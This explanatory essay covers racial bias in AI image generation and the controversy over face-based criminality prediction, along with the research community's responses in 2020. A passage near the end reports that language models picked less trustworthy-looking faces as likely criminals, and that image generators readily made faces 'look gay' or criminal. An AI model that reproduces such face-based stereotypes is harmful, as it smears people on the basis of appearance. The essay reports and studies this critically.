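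A third possibility was that suitable faces existed within the region but the search missed them. Restarting the search from enough random points should then have found them, but the team reported that it did not. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and the team cited a study by Salminen and colleagues, who had found that 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's faces were white, 13.8 per cent Asian and 10.1 per cent Black.

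The artist Mario Klingemann got a different result when he restarted the search from different random points. Using the same StyleGAN model and the same pixelated image of Obama, he obtained more varied faces, including more non-white ones. He blamed PULSE's way of selecting faces, not the data. The two findings are hard to compare because Klingemann used his own search method and showed a handful of faces from one photograph, while the Duke team gave no figures for its restarts. His search may also have strayed further from the faces that StyleGAN normally produces. Still, his pictures show that StyleGAN could draw non-white faces that fitted the input, so the way a program searches can affect which faces it finds.

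A generator can also add to the skew of its training data. Tan and colleagues scored how unevenly sets of faces were split between Black and non-Black, with zero meaning an even split. The training photographs scored 0.576, and the faces generated by StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, scored 0.603, so most of the imbalance was already in the photographs and training increased it slightly.

### A controlled test with cats and dogs

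Nobody can rerun the Obama case with every cause held fixed, but researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a simpler version of it. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, start from a short argument about probability. Suppose that 80 per cent of the animals in a population are dogs and 20 per cent are cats, and that the pictures are so blurred that none is more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Even for the most cat-like picture, the probability that it shows a dog is

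(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always picks the more likely animal will therefore draw a dog every time, and cats, which make up 20 per cent of the population, will never appear in its output. This is bias amplification, in which an algorithm's output is more skewed towards the majority than its training data. The program would draw a cat only if the evidence favoured a cat by more than four to one.

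PULSE does not calculate such probabilities, so the argument fits it only loosely. The experiment is more direct evidence. Jalal and colleagues trained generators on different mixtures of cats and dogs, shrank test photographs to 8 × 8 pixels and counted how many animals were reconstructed as the wrong species. They compared PULSE with posterior sampling, a method that draws at random from the plausible originals in proportion to their probability. When the training data had four dogs to every cat, the test photographs did too.

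| Training data | Method | Cats wrong | Dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | PULSE | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 |

The results support LeCun on the role of data. When most of the training images were of cats, PULSE turned almost all the dogs into cats, much as he had predicted for a system trained on faces from Senegal. LeCun had also recommended equalising the categories during training. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the skew largely vanished, except when the input was a single pixel. About a third of the animals still came back as the wrong species, but the errors were spread evenly.

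The results also support the critics who had told LeCun that algorithms can amplify a skew in the data. With the first mixture, cats made up 20 per cent of the photographs but only about 5 per cent of PULSE's output. Posterior sampling, using the same training data, produced about 18 per cent cats. The training data matched the population exactly, so they were not biased in the sense of misrepresenting it. LeCun's statement holds for PULSE only if "biased" data means data with unequal groups, a definition that would also cover a collection that accurately reflected a mostly white country.

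Even posterior sampling got 56 per cent of the cats wrong but only 12 per cent of the dogs, because it makes roughly the same number of errors in each direction. If a picture is two-thirds likely to show a dog, the chance that it shows a cat and the method draws a dog is 1/3 × 2/3, the same as the chance that it shows a dog and the method draws a cat (2/3 × 1/3). Equal numbers of errors are a larger share of a smaller group, so the minority always has the higher error rate.

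Developers can equalise the error rates by giving the groups equal weight, but the output then no longer matches the make-up of the population. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can achieve both when one group is a majority and the blur can hide who belongs to it. Whether the rates are equal also depends on how the groups are defined. If a method has equal rates for white and Asian people, it cannot also have them for white, South Asian and East Asian people, unless it never confuses the two Asian groups. Even with more data, people still have to decide which groups count and which kind of fairness matters more, which is closer to Gebru's concern than to LeCun's.

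### Skew in newer image generators

Commercial image generators still have strong defaults. In January 2026, Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral descriptions, such as "a person" and "someone", for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). A classifier labelled 96.4 per cent of the 3,200 faces as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black. Women made up 93.7 per cent of Gemini's people, while 70.6 per cent of GPT's were men. The racial labels are rough, because the classifier called nearly all of both models' faces white even though Gemini's had a noticeably wider range of skin tones. Open models also have skewed defaults. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) covers eight of them, Western and Chinese, and the people generated by all eight were far from matching the racial make-up of the world's population.

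Such audits cannot show how much of the skew comes from the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They left the trained models unchanged and varied only the settings used to generate images. In tests where they knew the skew of the training data, some settings produced less skew than the data and others produced more. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent depending on the number of steps.

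## The letter against predicting criminality, and the conferences' commitments

While LeCun and Gebru were arguing about PULSE, other researchers were campaigning against an unpublished paper. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania had announced software that it said could "predict if someone is a criminal based solely on a picture of their face". The university claimed 80 per cent accuracy and "no racial bias", according to the press release quoted in Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be* (2020). The developers were Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student and former New York police officer, and two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian. They wanted to help police prevent crime.

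People on Twitter ridiculed the claim, and the university deleted the release. Ashby said the team would draft a new one to address the concerns, according to Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*. But the university had also said the paper would appear in a book from Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, and the planned publication drew a more organised protest in June.

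### The coalition's letter

On 23 June the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of scientists, social scientists and technicians, published an open letter to Springer. Within days about 1,700 people had signed it, including Google and Microsoft staff. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* quotes the letter's three demands. The coalition wanted Springer to withdraw its offer of publication and explain how it had evaluated the paper. It also wanted Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and admit its part in encouraging such work. The third demand was that all publishers refuse similar studies.

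The coalition mainly argued that criminal justice data record what police and courts do, not who commits crimes. It cited studies showing that people of colour are treated more harshly than white people in similar situations at every stage of the legal process. Suppose that two groups of the same size commit a crime equally often, but police arrest offenders from one group twice as often. Software that predicted arrests perfectly would flag twice as many people from that group, and a test against arrest records would find no errors. The coalition concluded that nobody could build an unbiased predictor of criminality, "because the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased".

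Springer announced on 23 June that it would not publish the paper. Two days later it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper, that the series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June after peer review, and that the authors had learned of the decision on 22 June. If those dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, even though the announcement made it look like an immediate success. The dates rest on Springer's word, because it kept the details of the review confidential. The ridicule in May could still have influenced the editor, who made the decision about six weeks later.

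Springer did not explain its criteria, and its statement did not include the condemnation the coalition wanted. The signatories said they would keep pressing for it and for publishers in general to refuse such research, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020). Chelsea Barabas, an MIT doctoral student who helped write the letter, said race science kept coming back "because publishers publish it".

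### Bowyer's critique of the experiments

The coalition's argument would apply even to a flawless experiment. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020), submitted on 4 June and later revised, addressed flaws in the experiments themselves. The university and one of the Harrisburg paper's authors refused to give MIT Technology Review a copy of that paper. The critique instead examined published studies that made similar claims. One of these, by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall, had appeared in a Springer journal and reported 97 per cent accuracy.

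Bowyer and colleagues found several confounds in it, meaning irrelevant differences between two sets of data that a model can learn in place of the intended one. All the "criminal" faces came from a collection of printed mugshots that NIST had digitised with a single model of camera. All the "non-criminal" faces came from five other collections, which contained photographs of live people taken with various cameras. Hashemi and Hall had converted the photographs from colour to grey, while the mugshots were already grey. The file formats differed too. A neural network picks up any consistent difference like these, so it could score 97 per cent by recognising scanned prints. Hashemi and Hall had noticed that the sources differed but thought this had helped the network only slightly.

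To show how accurate such differences could make a classifier, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 faces from the NIST mugshots and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of ordinary photographs. They trained a simple program on 60 per cent of the images, using only the directions of edges in small patches of each picture, and tested it on the rest. It told the two collections apart with 95.86 per cent accuracy. They then ran it on 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, in which almost no one was likely to have a conviction, and it labelled 63 per cent of them criminal. The program had learned to distinguish two sources of pictures, and it had to assign each FERET picture to one of them.

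This shows that the shortcut is enough to produce an accuracy close to Hashemi and Hall's 97 per cent, so their figure is not evidence that criminals have distinctive faces. It does not prove that their network used the same shortcut.

Better data could remove the confound. Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record, or faces cropped from the same group photograph. Even then, a criminal record would depend on whom police arrest and courts convict, so the coalition's objection would still apply.

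Bowyer and colleagues also doubt that any data would be good enough, because being a criminal is not a stable property that a face could reveal. A person's face does not change distinctively when they plan a crime, commit it, go to prison or are released, yet a developer must decide at which of these points the label changes. Using marijuana can be legal in one US state and a crime in another. Mugshots are especially poor labels, since US police take them on arrest, before any conviction.

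### Wu and Zhang's defence

Bowyer and colleagues also criticised a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who had trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of them labelled as criminals. Their best classifier was right 89.5 per cent of the time. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), Wu and Zhang said they had wanted to know whether machines could form first impressions of strangers as people do, and had expected the software to refute physiognomy, the old belief that faces reveal character. They admitted that treating court convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight".

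They also strongly opposed any practical use of their method, and gave a calculation to show why it would fail. The classifier flagged 89 per cent of the criminals and 7 per cent of the other men. Taking China's crime rate as 0.36 per cent, the chance that a flagged man is a criminal is

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4 per cent

Police would therefore stop about 22 innocent men for each criminal. If Harrisburg's software had been right 80 per cent of the time for both criminals and everyone else, the same calculation would mean that only 1.4 per cent of the people it flagged were criminals. These low rates are a good reason not to give such software to the police, but they don't show whether the classifier had found anything real in the faces.

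On that question their defence is weaker. They had cropped the pictures so that the classifiers could not rely on collars. They had also assigned the labels at random and found that the classifiers then failed. That result is some evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples, but not against a confound, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between each label and the photograph's source. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents.

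Wu and Zhang conceded that they could not control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they did. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* adds that grooming and clothing reflect class, which is closely tied to the chance of arrest and conviction. All the men were Chinese, so race cannot explain Wu and Zhang's results, and the coalition's claim about racial bias does not directly apply. Its wider point still applies if Chinese police and courts treat poor men more harshly than rich ones.

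### Whether a letter should decide what gets published

Wu and Zhang asked whether science should give way to "populism", and one could ask the same about the coalition's letter. The number of signatures does not show whether a paper is sound, and the public had seen only a press release. The letter's demand that publishers refuse all similar studies is the hardest to defend. Read literally, it could rule out a careful test with twins, even one that found no effect.

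But ordinary peer review has a poor record with this kind of research. Reviewers approved Hashemi and Hall's paper despite its obvious confounds. Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew it in *Retraction Note* because they had not sought their ethics committee's approval, and did not mention the confounds. Something similar happened later with software meant to detect autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that the publisher planned to retract 38 papers and book chapters that relied on photos of children's faces downloaded from websites. Nobody could confirm which of the children had autism. At least 90 publications had cited some version of the dataset.

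Bowyer and colleagues propose that, instead of banning the topic, reviewers reject any paper in which the pictures for each label come from different sources. A reviewer can usually check this from the description of the data. The rule would have stopped Hashemi and Hall's paper, and it seems a better way to screen papers than a petition. It would not satisfy the coalition, which objected to the research question as well as the methods.

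By 2026 researchers were finding that general-purpose AI models would judge criminality from faces if asked. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. The model picked the face that people find less trustworthy in 68.7 per cent of 540 trials, and in 91 per cent when the two faces differed most. The researchers had chosen crimes that the model would answer questions about, so the result does not show how often it would refuse. They did not ask newer models about crime, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly relied on faces even more than GPT-4o did when judging competence.

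Image generators can also reproduce such stereotypes. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that models from Google and OpenAI nearly always refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay, yet often complied with requests to make a face "look gay". The paper reports similar stereotyping when the request concerns criminality. Unlike the Harrisburg team, the makers of these models do not advertise them as detectors of criminals, but a user who asks one to compare two suspects may still get an answer, and that use does not go through peer review.

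### What the conferences promised

Researchers also looked at their own institutions in June 2020. AI conference organisers decide which papers the field reads and who gives its main talks, so they could make changes without waiting for a company or a legislature.

On 2 June NeurIPS (2020) published a short statement from its board, which mourned Floyd and other Black people who had died and affirmed that "Black lives matter". It also gave all authors 48 more hours to submit, until 5 June. Synced reported that Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, had written to the organisers about the disruption and the conference's aim of increasing diversity. The extension gave people affected by the protests time to finish, but it gave their competitors the same time, and the board promised nothing beyond it. Two researchers, Erin Grant and Nicolas Le Roux, compiled a list on their own of mentors whom Black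 authors could ask for advice, according to The Next Web (2020).

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, took a sentence of mourning almost word for word from the NeurIPS statement. But ACL also condemned "academic structures that prevent Black scientists from thriving in our community", which placed part of the problem inside the field. It said it had expanded its diversity programmes and was committed to improving them, but it gave no date or measure, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had failed.

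FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, made a more specific promise. Its general chairs, Isaac, Elish and Richard Zemel, wrote to their community that they would make the leadership and invited speakers more diverse "this year", with an emphasis on people of colour and on Black and Indigenous people. They acknowledged failures at earlier conferences and invited suggestions. Because conferences publish the names of their organisers and speakers, outsiders could compare one year with the next. But the chairs set no target number, so even one additional speaker might have counted as success.

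Black researchers asked for changes in how the field works day to day. On 8 June, Black in Computing published *An Open Letter & Call to Action to the Computing Community* (2020). Later that month Devin Guillory, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (2020), a guide for colleagues who wanted to help but did not know how. He argued that the field contributes to anti-Black racism both actively and passively, and proposed steps for faculty, graduate students and conferences. Guillory could not make anyone adopt his proposals, but a department can check whether it has taken a particular step, which it cannot do with a declaration of solidarity.

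Some researchers think the field's attention has since moved elsewhere. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness in the literature on AI safety, a branch of the field that has become prominent in research and policy. Work on racial bias, including tests of face recognition and image generators, has continued in other branches.

### The broader impact statement

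In February 2020, the NeurIPS organisers announced that every paper must include a broader impact statement, a section on the possible social consequences of the work. This was the conference's most demanding new rule that year, and it was unrelated to the protests. Authors were writing these statements when the board extended the deadline in June.

The rule was easy to enforce because reviewers could see whether the section was there, but it could not ensure that authors thought hard about harm. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that authors raised issues such as privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific they were about the consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers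 for *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that authors had needed clearer guidance and better incentives.

NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021. Its questions included whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors are less likely to overlook the question in this format, but they can also more easily give a one-word answer.

### Counting Black researchers

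The few figures on Black researchers in AI from before the protests are very low. Gebru recalled counting six Black people at a NeurIPS conference with an estimated 8,500 attendees, and in 2017 she co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021* gives more systematic figures. Among US residents who completed a doctorate in AI in 2019, 2.4 per cent were Black and about 45 per cent were white. These figures leave out international students, who earned most of the new AI doctorates in North America.

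Even a clear rise since then would not show that the commitments worked. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so many who graduated in the early 2020s had started before Floyd's murder. Black in AI was already running workshops and helping applicants. The pandemic moved conferences online in the same year, which spared researchers the cost of travel and the visa refusals that had kept many Africans away. Several major conferences also made their statements within weeks of one another, so it is hard to find similar conferences without such statements for comparison.
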